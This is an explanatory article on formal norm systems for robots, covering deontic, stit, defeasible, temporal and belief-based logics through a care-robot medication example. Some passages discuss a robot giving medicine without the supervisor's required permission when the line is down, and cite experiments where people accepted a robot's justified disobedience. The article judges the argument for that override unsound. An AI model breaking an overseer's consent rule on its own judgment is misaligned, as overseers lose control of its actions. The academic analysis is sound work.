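# Formal norm systems for robots: how they work and why few have been built

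## What a formal norm system for a robot is

A formal norm system for a robot is a set of explicit rules about what the robot must, may and must not do, together with a procedure that makes the robot's choice of action depend on those rules. The language of the rules has an exact semantics, which defines when each sentence is true and therefore what follows from any set of sentences. A few research groups have built such systems since about 2005, some on physical robots and some in simulation. The systems draw on the psychology of social norms, the logic of obligation, and robot planning methods.

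In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Scheutz describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It prepares food, makes sure the person takes the prescribed medicine, and has the goal of keeping the person's pain as low as possible. It also has an obligation to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. This medication rule can be written in one line, but it is hard to make a robot follow it.

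### Norms

Here, "norm" means something narrower than "rule". *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand of each other that they do so. "Action" includes omissions, mental acts, and bringing about an outcome by any means.

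The second condition separates norms from preferences, goals and shared habits. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else, whereas queuing for the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. A goal can belong to a single agent and doesn't depend on anyone's demand. The care robot's goal of reducing pain would guide its planning even if no community had heard of it. Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity cover a much larger class of actions across many contexts, but a norm specifies what an agent should do in a particular context. This matters to an engineer because a planner can test an action against "knock before you enter a resident's room" but not against "dignity".

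Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition because a community might never have needed sanctions to uphold a particular norm. They also distinguish representing a norm from complying with it. An agent represents a norm if it knows that the two conditions hold, and it complies if it tries to follow the instruction because they hold. This is a demanding standard for a machine. A robot can store an instruction without any record of who follows or demands it, and then only the people who chose the rule know that it is a norm.

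The human overseers select the ethical rules and principles that will govern a particular robot. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) call this collection an ethical code in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. A hospital robot's code might combine norms that the staff already follow with new rules that the hospital created only for the robot, and the formal machinery handles both in the same way.

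### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Norms come in at least three types: prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions. Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, takes one of the three as basic and defines the others from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a scheme in which something is impermissible exactly when its negation is obligatory, and permissible exactly when its negation is not obligatory. For example, giving a tablet is impermissible if the robot is obliged to refrain from giving it, and permissible otherwise.

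In this scheme, every obligatory act is also permissible. This confuses newcomers because in everyday speech "you may" usually suggests that you may also choose not to. Logicians call an act with that choice "optional", meaning that neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory. Malle and colleagues use "permitted" in the everyday sense, since they gloss it as optional and place it halfway along a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed). A component that allows only "permissible" actions must use the logicians' sense of the word, or it would block actions the robot is obliged to take.

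The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic logic as a distinct field in 1951. Its benchmark system, standard deontic logic, adds one operator, O, to the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if ... then". The formula O p means that p ought to be the case. The system has two rules of inference and three axiom schemas, which are patterns whose instances all hold without proof.

| Part | In symbols | In words |
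|---|---|---|
| First schema | every tautology | Whatever is true by the form of "not", "and", "if" alone is an axiom |
| Second schema | O(p → q) → (O p → O q) | If a conditional ought to hold, and its "if" part ought to hold, then its "then" part ought to hold |
| Third schema | O p → ¬O¬p | If something ought to be so, it is not also the case that its opposite ought to be so |
| First rule | from a proof of p, infer O p | Whatever the logic can prove ought to be the case |
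| Second rule (modus ponens) | from p and p → q, infer q | From a conditional and its "if" part, infer the "then" part |

Bringsjord and colleagues stress that the first rule applies only to what somebody has proved, so the fact that a patient is in pain does not imply that she ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians accept the rule largely for convenience, because it places the system in a well-studied family of logics.

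For example, let g stand for "the patient receives the tablet" and c for "the robot consults the supervisor". Suppose that the ethical code contains O(g → c) and that a doctor's order adds O g. The second schema lets us derive O g → O c from O(g → c). Modus ponens with O g then gives O c, so the robot ought to consult the supervisor. The third schema gives ¬O¬c, so consulting is also permissible. Because no step requires judgement, a machine can carry out the derivation and a person can check it afterwards.

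The semantics behind the axioms uses possible worlds. For any situation, the acceptable worlds are those in which nobody violates the obligations that hold in that situation. Something is obligatory if it holds in all acceptable worlds, permissible if it holds in at least one, and impermissible if it holds in none. There must always be at least one acceptable world, which makes the third schema true. The actual world need not be acceptable, so the logic allows for broken obligations. However, it doesn't handle duties that arise from breaking another duty well, and it can't represent agents or their actions. Robot builders have therefore mostly looked to richer logics.

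Standard deontic logic also does not represent time. The formula O(g → c) requires the robot to consult the supervisor if it gives a tablet, but a robot that gave the tablet first and telephoned afterwards would satisfy it. Temporal logic can express the required order because its formulas are true or false of a sequence of states. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, adds operators for "in the next state", "always", "eventually" and "until". The medication rule can then be written as "the robot does not give the tablet until it has consulted the supervisor". Engineers have to choose between two versions of "until". The strong version also requires the consultation to take place at some point, while the weak version is satisfied if the robot never consults anyone and never gives a tablet. A rule against unauthorised medication needs the weak version, with a further clause that renews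 the ban after each dose.

Neither logic deals with chance. To handle it, robot planners often use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward for what happens. A solver searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy assigns an action to each state and later rewards usually count for less. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a norm about the past can have no effect unless the state records the relevant history, such as whether the consultation has taken place. The model also doesn't represent obligation, so a designer who wants norms in it can delete the forbidden actions or attach a penalty to each violation. Malle and colleagues point to an algorithm that combines linear temporal logic with a Markov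 decision process. It states norms in the logic and minimizes the total penalty for violations.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Plenty of robots behave safely with none of this apparatus. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that most of this field still uses. An implicit ethical agent, in Moor (2009), *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. His examples are cockpit alarms that warn of another aircraft on a collision path and cash machines that check the balance before they pay out. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. (Moor has two further classes, one weaker and one stronger: machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and full ethical agents with features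 such as consciousness and free will.)

A collision stop cuts a robot's motors when a distance reading falls below a threshold. The program has no terms for harm or persons, so the robot stops for a child in the same way as for a cardboard box. Scheutz classes robots with obstacle avoidance as implicit agents for this reason. His example of how the stop can go wrong is a warehouse robot that halts because a worker is close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. A rule that forbids giving medication without the patient's consent cannot be written as a sensor threshold. The robot needs terms for patient, medicine and consent, some account of who may consent for an unconscious patient, and a way to resolve conflicts between the rule and a doctor's order. Once it has these, the designers can change the rule without rebuilding the robot, and the robot can report which rule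 stopped it.

Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A single line of code that keeps the drug drawer shut unless a consent box is ticked falls in between.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, go further and object to the way Moor draws the line. His test looks at a machine's internal reasoning, and they regard modern artificial agents as too complex and opaque for anyone to apply it. They propose an external test for explicit agency with two conditions. The best available theory for predicting the agent's behaviour must single out certain actions as ethical, and it must be impossible to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions. An agent that cannot violate the norm is implicit, so they classify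 an unmanned vehicle with an ethical governor as implicit. An ethical governor is a component that checks the actions a controller proposes and can veto or replace them.

Their test suits the questions of legal liability they apply it to, because a product designed to be unable to misbehave is defective if it does. Applied to norm systems, the test has the odd result that a robot becomes less explicit the more completely its designer proves that it will keep its norms, however much it reasons about them. The objection about opacity is also much weaker here, because a formal norm system is the part of the robot whose rules and inferences people can read. Moor's version is more useful for these machines, with "explicit" meaning only that the robot's software represents norms and reasons over them.

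### From a stored rule to an action

Such a system has five parts: stored norms, context recognition, a reasoner, action selection and explanation. A particular robot may merge two of them or lack one. The medication rule passes through the five parts in the order listed.

The system first has to store its knowledge as formulas, which Bringsjord and colleagues divide into three sets. The first set formalises the ethical code. The second holds general truths unrelated to ethics, for example that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The third describes the robot's workplace, including its floor plan. The medication rule belongs to the first set and could be written as "for every patient p and medicine m, if the robot has not consulted the supervisor about m for p, then giving m to p is forbidden". The duty to relieve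 pain can be a separate norm in the same set. Every word in these formulas has to be a declared symbol, so somebody must decide in advance to include patients, medicines and consultations.

Bringsjord and colleagues gave two reasons for using the formal language. The first was that machines could not work directly with English, which was true in 2006, but language models now routinely take instructions in English. The second reason still holds. English has no fixed rules for what follows from what, so nobody can prove that a robot given instructions in English will keep to them.

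Next the robot has to establish that the rule applies. This requires grounding, the link between a symbol in a rule and something the sensors can detect. Some symbols in the medication rule are much harder to ground than others. The robot can check its own call log to see whether it has consulted the supervisor, but it needs some form of recognition to tell whether the person in the bed is the patient named in the record. In Scheutz's story the robot also reads pain from a facial expression, which is harder still. Knowing the context also keeps the work manageable. Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every possible course of action with every norm could quickly lead to a computational explosion. A robot that has established that it is in a bedroom with a patient who wants medicine can ignore the norms for kitchens.

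The reasoner then combines the norms with the facts. Suppose that the patient wakes in severe pain and asks for a painkiller, and that the log contains no record of a consultation. The reasoner can then derive that giving the painkiller is forbidden, but only if the designers have added a principle that a consultation missing from the log did not happen, because the log has no entry stating this. In other cases the reasoner may fail to prove either that an action is permissible or that it is forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues want the robot to suspend its behaviour in such cases while human overseers settle the matter.

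After judging whether one action is permissible, the robot must still choose what to do. Scheutz considers a designer who starts with a decision rule of the form "in situation S, do A" and adds a check that A is not in the set of impermissible actions. The robot may then end up doing nothing. The designer can therefore add "no action" to the set wherever doing nothing would be wrong, and have the robot choose the best of the remaining permissible actions. In the bedroom, the painkiller would score highest on pain relief, but the check removes it. The robot can still help the patient into a more comfortable position or call the supervisor. Norms can also supply goals. Malle and colleagues propose that prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions stop the pursuit of a goal. Under this scheme, the duty to consult makes calling the supervisor a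 goal. Once the robot has consulted the supervisor, the log changes, the same query gets a different answer, and the robot may fetch the tablet.

Scheutz then supposes that the wireless connection fails, so the robot cannot reach anyone. It has evidence that the painkiller would be harmless, but giving the tablet would break the medication rule, and withholding it would leave the patient in needless pain. This is a norm conflict, in which every available action violates at least one norm. The last of Scheutz's repairs cannot resolve it because no action is permissible. He considers letting the robot fall back on the action its ordinary utility function ranks highest, but rejects this because that function may not reflect how serious each violation is.

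The remaining part is explanation. A robot that reaches its decision by inference has a record of the steps and can turn it into a sentence such as "I have not given you the tablet because I must first speak to the supervisor, and the line is down." Bringsjord and colleagues require that the proofs come with explanations in ordinary English, so that overseers can follow them. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot that has only learned which behaviour people approve of can report that an action ranked best, but cannot cite a norm. Some evidence suggests that people care about such justifications. Scheutz reports that in earlier experiments with Paul Schermerhorn, people accepted a robot's disobedience in the interest of a team's goal as long as the robot justified it. Moor would judge a robot's ethical competence mainly by its justifications, because people disagree too often about the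 right decision to use their verdicts as the standard.

### What counts, and what does not

A piece of work counts as a formal norm system for a robot if it meets three conditions: its norms are sentences in a language with exact semantics, a program draws conclusions from them, and the program bears on the choices of a physical or simulated robot. The first condition excludes codes of conduct written in English, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and robots that learn acceptable behaviour from rewards without representing norms. The second excludes the large philosophical literature on logics that nobody has implemented.

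The third rules out most of the computer science on norms, which concerns software agents, programs that act on their own behalf or for a user and interact by exchanging messages. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) surveys the field's languages and tools. The architectures it describes keep the norms in one central place, as the rules of an organisation or an electronic institution. Agents may take the norms into account when they decide, or the system may enforce them through monitoring and sanctions. A system called ISLANDER goes further and makes it impossible for an agent to violate a norm. In another, OPERA, the norms attach to roles and an agent remains free to ignore them.

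Part of this carries over to robots, especially the methods for finding contradictions in a set of rules before it takes effect. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a legislator who wants to know whether draft traffic rules could require a driver to grant and deny right of way at the same moment. A hospital could check a draft code for its robots in the same way. But Alechina and colleagues also report that the tools for analysing norms had been tried only on small case studies, even in the field where they were developed.

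Recognising when a norm applies and enforcing it do not carry over so easily. In an electronic auction, a bid arrives as a message already labelled as a bid, so there is little doubt that the norm about bids applies, whereas the care robot has to work out from a camera and a microphone that someone has asked for medicine. The designer of an open marketplace has to rely on detecting and punishing violations, because other people control the programs that enter it. A robot's designer controls the program that chooses the action and can have it check the norms first, which matters a great deal when a violation means that a patient has swallowed the wrong tablet.

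## The logics in which robot norms have been written

Standard deontic logic is the obvious language for an ethical code because it has an operator for "ought" and little else to learn. It breaks down when somebody has already violated a duty or when two duties conflict, and a care robot is bound to meet both situations. Logicians have responded with other languages that add agents, exceptions, order in time, degrees of obligation or beliefs. With each of these, either a designer can no longer state some norms or a machine may need more time to reach a conclusion.

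### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a set of obligations that people find consistent but from which standard deontic logic derives a contradiction. Bringsjord and colleagues give it a medical setting. A surgeon, Jones, ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to operate. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to. Jones does not operate. Let s stand for "Jones operates" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

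| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O s | given |
| 2 | O(s → t) | given |
| 3 | ¬s → O¬t | given |
| 4 | ¬s | given |
| 5 | O s → O t | line 2 and the second schema |
| 6 | O t | lines 1 and 5, modus ponens |
| 7 | O¬t | lines 3 and 4, modus ponens |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | line 6 and the third schema |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that stored these four sentences could prove every action both permissible and forbidden, including actions that have nothing to do with the surgeon. A safeguard that allows only provably permissible actions would therefore allow every action.

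O stands outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, which might suggest a bad translation. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, try the alternatives on a parallel story about fast food, and their results carry over to the surgeon. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), the contradiction disappears, but the line now follows from line 1 alone. Jones operates in every acceptable world, so any sentence that begins "if he does not operate" is true in all of them, even "if he does not operate, he tells the patient he will." If line 2 becomes s → O t, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Either change makes one of the four sentences redundant, although logicians widely agree that all four are independent.

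Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because another obligation has been violated. Representing time in the logic resolves some puzzles about such obligations, since a robber's punishment comes after the robbery. It does not resolve others, such as an example that Pigozzi and van der Torre take from Prakken and Sergot, in which there ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and there is a dog. Even a robot that never breaks a rule needs obligations of this kind because, as Bringsjord and colleagues point out, the people it works with will break some. For example, a care robot that finds an unauthorised dose in the night nurse's record has to work out what it ought to do next.

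The classic repair, from the late 1960s, gives the obligation operator two arguments. O(t | s) means that t ought to be the case given s, and it is true when t holds in the best of the worlds where s holds, which requires a ranking of worlds. In the surgeon example, the best world is the one where Jones operates and says so, followed by the one where he operates without saying so, then the one where he does neither, and last the one where he promises an operation and does not perform it. All four sentences fit this ranking. But suppose Jones is not going to operate and wants to know his duty now. Factual detachment would let him infer O¬t from O(¬t | ¬s) and the fact ¬s, while deontic detachment would let him infer O t from O(t | s) and O s. Allowing both steps brings the contradiction back. In the usual version O¬t does not follow from the four sentences, which is a serious loss for a robot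 because it has to act on unconditional duties.

### The care-robot dilemma

Standard deontic logic also fails when nobody has done anything wrong. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) shows this with the care robot that cannot reach its supervisor. Let a stand for "the robot gives the painkiller", h for "the robot has permission to give it" and q for "the patient is in pain". The diamond ◇ means "it is physically possible that".

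| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬h → O¬a | the medication rule |
| 2 | q → O a | the duty to relieve pain |
| 3 | ¬h | fact |
| 4 | q | observation |
| 5 | O¬a | lines 1 and 3, modus ponens |
| 6 | O a | lines 2 and 4, modus ponens |
| 7 | ¬◇(a ∧ ¬a) | the robot cannot both give and withhold |

These seven lines describe a robot that has two duties and cannot fulfil both, but so far they contain no contradiction. Adding the third schema of standard deontic logic creates one, because O a then implies ¬O¬a, which contradicts line 5.

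Scheutz and Malle also try the Kantian principle that ought implies can, O p → ◇p. Applying it to lines 5 and 6 separately produces no contradiction, since the robot can give the tablet and can also withhold it. The contradiction arises only if O a and O¬a are merged into O(a ∧ ¬a). The principle then yields ◇(a ∧ ¬a), which line 7 denies. Standard deontic logic allows the merger, but some weaker logics do not, and in those a robot can have both duties without contradiction.

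Scheutz and Malle suggest that the same principle might resolve the robot's dilemma. The robot has a duty to obtain permission, but it cannot do so with the line down, so the duty does not hold. They argue that the robot can then also drop the rule against medicating without permission. It gives the painkiller and records its reasoning for the supervisor.

The first half of this argument is sound. If g stands for "the robot obtains permission", then O g → ◇g and ¬◇g together yield ¬O g. The second half is unsound because the ban in line 1 is a separate formula that now requires only that the robot not give a tablet, which it can always do. Ought-implies-can therefore gives no reason to drop the ban. Without O g, lines 1 and 3 still yield O¬a, and the dilemma is unchanged.

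The argument still fails if the operator goes in front of the rule. Suppose the overseers write O(a → h), meaning that the robot ought to give the drug only if it has permission. Together with O a, the second schema yields O h. But the robot cannot have permission, so ought-implies-can yields ¬O h. One premise must be dropped, and the logic doesn't require that it be the medication rule. A robot that keeps the rule can prove ¬O a, which releases it from the duty to give the painkiller and leaves the patient in pain.

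The release needs an extra premise, that the ban exists only to make the robot ask and lapses when asking is impossible. Many people would accept this for a mild painkiller the robot knows is harmless. They would be much less likely to accept it for morphine, because a rule requiring a second person's consent matters most when that person is absent. The premise would be dangerous as a general principle, since any broken connection would cancel every permission rule in the code. The overseers would have to write the exception themselves for the cases they have in mind.

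Such conflicts can arise without a contrived story. Scheutz and Malle consider a case in which somebody is harmed whether or not the robot performs an action. If the robot has duties to obey and to avoid harm, it faces a dilemma once a person orders it to perform the action or to refrain.

### Agents and their choices

The formula O s means that an operation ought to take place, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for it, which matters on a ward with two robots and several nurses. Stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", can express that an agent brings something about. In 2001 the philosopher John Horty gave it an operator for "the agent ought to see to it that". Bringsjord and colleagues chose Horty's logic for their robots because it can express both what an agent does and what it ought to do.

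Horty's operator expresses what an agent ought to do, which can differ from what ought to be the case. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a gambling example that shows the difference. An agent with five dollars can keep the money, or gamble it and end up with ten dollars or nothing. The agent does best by gambling and winning, so if we judge by the best possible outcome, it ought to be the case that the agent gambles. Yet nothing in the example makes gambling a duty. Horty therefore ranks actions. One action is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and the reverse does not hold. Neither gambling nor keeping the money is better in this sense, so the agent has no duty to do either. A care robot that judged by best outcomes would have a duty to give an untested drug whenever the drug's best possible result was better than that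 of the usual one.

Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, illustrate the semantics with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who ride towards each other on a British road. Each can keep left or keep right, so there are four possible outcomes. Jade's choice narrows these to two, Kai's choice determines which of the two occurs, and neither can stop the other from choosing. Traffic law requires both to keep left. In this model, Jade ought to see to it that she keeps left, but she has no duty to see to it that they don't collide, because Kai might keep right.

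The logic can describe a violation, since "Jade ought to keep left, she could, and she sees to it that she doesn't" is a consistent formula. However, the operator still satisfies the second and third schemas, so Chisholm's four sentences produce the same contradiction as before. The logic also rules out the care-robot dilemma. Every model gives each agent at least one obligatory choice, and ought-implies-can is a theorem, so lines 5 and 6 can never both be true. An engineer who enters both rules and the facts therefore gets an inconsistent set of formulas. Lyon and van Berkel propose checking whether an agent can still fulfil all its duties together, which would at least reveal the clash before the robot acts.

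Murakami gave Horty's logic a complete set of axioms in 2004 and showed that it is decidable, which means that some procedure can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem. Turning this into software took much longer. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded the logic in a proof-checking system in 2005, but it had no search that was guaranteed to stop. Bringsjord's group later moved to a larger language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Lyon and van Berkel describe their proof search as the first for these logics that always terminates. It returns either a proof or a model in which the formula is false, and a person can inspect either one. They concede that such methods may not be best when a decision has to be fast.

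That caution has a mathematical reason. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) examines how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true in stit logic without time or obligation. For one agent the problem is NP-complete, which means that a machine can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case. For several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, and no fast general method exists for such problems. Horty's logic contains this simpler one, so the same problem is at least as hard there. These are worst cases, so a small ethical code may still cause no trouble.

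So far, people have applied the logic mostly to self-driving cars. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) used it to state rules from Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proposal and derived undesirable consequences from them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) added and implemented algorithms that determine whether a system has a given obligation. Work on the logic itself continues, for example in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025).

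### Rules with exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic is designed to handle the kind of exception that the care robot's overseers need. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. In the notation of *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), "Order ⇒O Pay" means that anyone who places an order normally ought to pay. The arrow ⇒P introduces a permission instead. The designer can rank one rule above another and can also write "defeaters", which block a conclusion without establishing one of their own.

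The separate arrow for permission prevents a common mistake. Suppose drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. If the designer writes the exception as an obligation and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn.

For the care robot, the overseers could write:

- r1: ¬Permission ⇒O ¬Give
- r2: Pain, LineDown, Harmless ⇒P Give
- r2 is stronger than r1

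The robot may then give a harmless painkiller when the line is down, while for morphine r2 does not apply and the ban stands. This is the release that ought-implies-can could not justify, with its conditions in plain view. (SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, also attach exceptions to a rule, in something closer to English.)

If the overseers write the duty as "Pain ⇒O Give" and forget to rank it against r1, neither conclusion follows. Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency vehicle at a park closed to vehicles. Since neither entering nor staying out is provably forbidden, both count as weakly permitted. The same would hold for giving and withholding the painkiller. This avoids a contradiction, but it makes an unresolved conflict indistinguishable from a matter on which the code has no rule, and a robot builder would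 surely want the conflict to raise an alarm instead.

The logic handles violated duties with a chain of fallback duties. Under the rule "Invoice ⇒O PayBy7Days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest", a customer must pay within seven days. If they don't, they must pay five per cent interest, and if they don't pay that, they must pay ten. A customer who pays the ten per cent has still complied with the contract, though to a lower degree. This suits commercial law better than hospital care. If a robot gave a patient an unauthorised drug and then reported the violation, few people would say it had complied.

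Pigozzi and van der Torre raise a more general worry about logics of this type, using the example of a cottage that should have no fence, whose fence should be white if it has one, and which should have a fence if it is near a cliff. A fence near a cliff is an exception to the ban, while a fence anywhere else violates it. If the logic withdraws the ban whenever a fence exists, it cannot distinguish the exception from the violation. The system of Governatori and colleagues avoids at least part of this problem, because it allows "a ought to be" and "a is false" to hold together and treats the combination as a violation.

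The strongest argument for this family is speed. Governatori and colleagues show that their logic has linear complexity, so reasoning time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. In return, designers give up some expressive power, such as the ability to put one obligation inside another.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a defeasible deontic logic to steer agents that learn from rewards. The paper notes that when an agent's own actions have made full compliance impossible, the designer may want to penalise each remaining action by a different amount, but a ranking of rules only determines which norm prevails. Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder still, and the paper leaves open whether an agent can learn to handle them without further help from the component that supervises its norms.

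### Order in time

Temporal logic can express that permission comes before the dose, but researchers dispute whether it can express obligation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable for real-life norms because of a paradox that combines obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that the paradox rules out only one translation, in which "obligatory" becomes "always true" and "permitted" becomes "eventually true". That translation was implausible to begin with. She shows that, for the same example, ordinary linear temporal logic can specify exactly which runs, or sequences of states, satisfy the norms.

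Her reply succeeds for a robot that only has to keep its behaviour within bounds, because its planner can use a formula to identify which runs comply. The objection still has some force for a robot that has to reason about its duties. If a run breaks the formula, the formula is false on that run, but this does not determine what the robot ought to do next unless the designer has written another formula for that case. Shea-Blymyer likewise considers temporal logic alone inappropriate for reasoning about obligations, and would use it together with a deontic logic.

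*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) uses temporal logic more modestly, to state norms for a planner that minimizes violations.

### Degrees of obligation

In all these logics, a thing is either obligatory or not. Malle and colleagues point out that people make finer distinctions, from "it is suggested" to "it is required" and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden", and largely agree on the order of such phrases. Their scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed) is meant to capture these distinctions.

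They also object to writing a norm as "if context C holds, then A is obligatory" with the ordinary logical arrow. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so a robot in the kitchen would count as satisfying every conceivable norm of this form about bedrooms, including absurd ones. In their alternative, the operator takes the action and the context as a pair.

A single value of 0.5 could mean that an action is known to be optional, or that half the evidence supports a ban and half supports a duty. Malle and colleagues cite a proposal that adds a confidence interval around the value. In an invented example, "give medicine without permission" might have the value 0.05 with an interval from 0 to 0.1, and "relieve severe pain" the value 0.85 with an interval from 0.6 to 0.95. If distance from 0.5 measures how strongly the community insists on a norm, the ban is stronger, at 0.45 against 0.35.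 But the interval for pain relief reaches 0.95, where the two norms would be equally strong, so the robot has reason to ask before relying on the difference.

The proposal uses the interval to represent prevalence, meaning how many people follow the norm. This seems a mistake because, by Malle and colleagues' own account, a community can go on demanding something strongly while fewer and fewer people do it. Everybody may then be quite certain what the norm is, yet a wide interval would wrongly indicate that they are unsure.

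### Norms that depend on beliefs

A robot acts on its beliefs, which may be incomplete. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) accounts for this in its norms ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Its logic is weaker than standard deontic logic because an obligation may apply only to a simple statement, never to a combination with "and" or "or". This restriction blocks the inference from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it", a long-standing problem in standard deontic logic. The designer then adds conditional norms, written O(p | c) for obligations and F(p | c) for prohibitions. When the condition c is true, the unconditional O p or F p follows.

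The weakening deals with both earlier problems. O a and F a can both be true without contradiction, so a designer can state the care-robot dilemma and the machine can keep reasoning. In Chisholm's example, if Jones does not operate, the condition for his duty to tell the patient is false, so only the ban on telling follows.

To choose an action, the system gives each norm a weight and looks for the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right, and another, with weight 2, forbids moving right when a cyclist is there. It is uncertain whether a cyclist is there. Moving right violates the second norm if there is a cyclist and neither norm if there isn't, while staying violates the first norm in both cases. The system compares the worst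 case for each action, so the car stays.

The belief operator B lets a designer write the car's uncertainty into the norm. F(right | B cyclist) forbids the move only if the car believes that a cyclist is there. F(right | ¬B¬cyclist) is safer because it forbids the move whenever the car cannot rule a cyclist out. If the duty to make way applies only when the car has ruled a cyclist out, it never conflicts with this second prohibition. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best decision according to the car's beliefs is then also the best according to the facts, provided that those beliefs are true. This agreement comes partly from how the norms now define a violation. A car that stays put because it cannot rule out a cyclist violates no norm, even if there is no cyclist and it is blocking an ambulance.

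The weights also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, because breaking both a duty and its fallback always carries a larger total penalty than breaking the duty alone. The logic cannot supply the weights, and someone has to choose them carefully when several norms interact.

### The medication rule in three notations

We can now use the rule "give no medicine without permission, and report any breach" as a comparison. Here, "until" has its weak sense.

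- **Defeasible deontic logic:** ¬Permission ⇒O ¬Give ⊗ Report
- **Linear temporal logic:** (¬give until permission) ∧ always(give → next(¬give until permission)). The duty to report is a separate formula, always(breach → eventually report), in which "breach" marks a dose without permission.
- **Belief-dependent logic:** F(give | ¬B permission) and O(report | B give ∧ ¬B permission)

Only the temporal version requires new permission for each dose. If the robot's log is corrupt and it cannot determine whether the supervisor agreed, only the belief version specifies what happens. The ban applies because the robot does not believe that it has permission.

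The three versions also behave differently when the line is down and the overseers have added a duty to give the painkiller to a patient in pain. In the defeasible version, the stronger rule prevails, but neither does if nobody has ranked them. In the temporal version, no run complies if permission never comes, so a planner that requires full compliance finds no plan. In the belief version, both the duty and the ban hold, and the robot commits the violation with the lower weight, so it withholds the drug if the ban has weight 3 and the duty has weight 2.

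### Expressiveness and cost compared

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic is NP-complete without beliefs, and they conjecture that it is PSPACE-complete with them. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, may take exponential time. Standard deontic logic is also PSPACE-complete, which follows from Ladner's 1977 work on modal logics, and so is linear temporal logic, as Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985. When all norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and decisions, Engesser and Ciabattoni can quickly translate the choice of action into weighted partial MaxSAT, an optimisation problem that is also hard in the worst case but has mature solvers. They have not yet implemented the translation or measured how it scales.

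| Logic | What a designer can express | A violated duty | Decidability or complexity | Use on robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Bringsjord and colleagues: what ought to be, without agents or actions | Pigozzi and van der Torre: Chisholm's sentences come out inconsistent or redundant | Ladner: PSPACE-complete | Bringsjord and colleagues: passed over in favour of Horty's logic |
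| Horty's deontic stit logic | Lyon and van Berkel: which agent ought to see to what, at a single moment | Lyon and van Berkel: a formula can describe the breach, but one agent's duties can never conflict | Bringsjord and colleagues: decidable. Balbiani and colleagues: NEXPTIME-complete for several agents, even without obligations | Shea-Blymyer: analysis of safety rules for self-driving cars. *Algorithmic Ethics*: implemented check for obligations |
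| Defeasible deontic logic | Governatori and colleagues: exceptions, priorities and explicit permissions | Governatori and colleagues: a chain of fallback duties | Governatori and colleagues: linear | *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*: guidance for learning agents |
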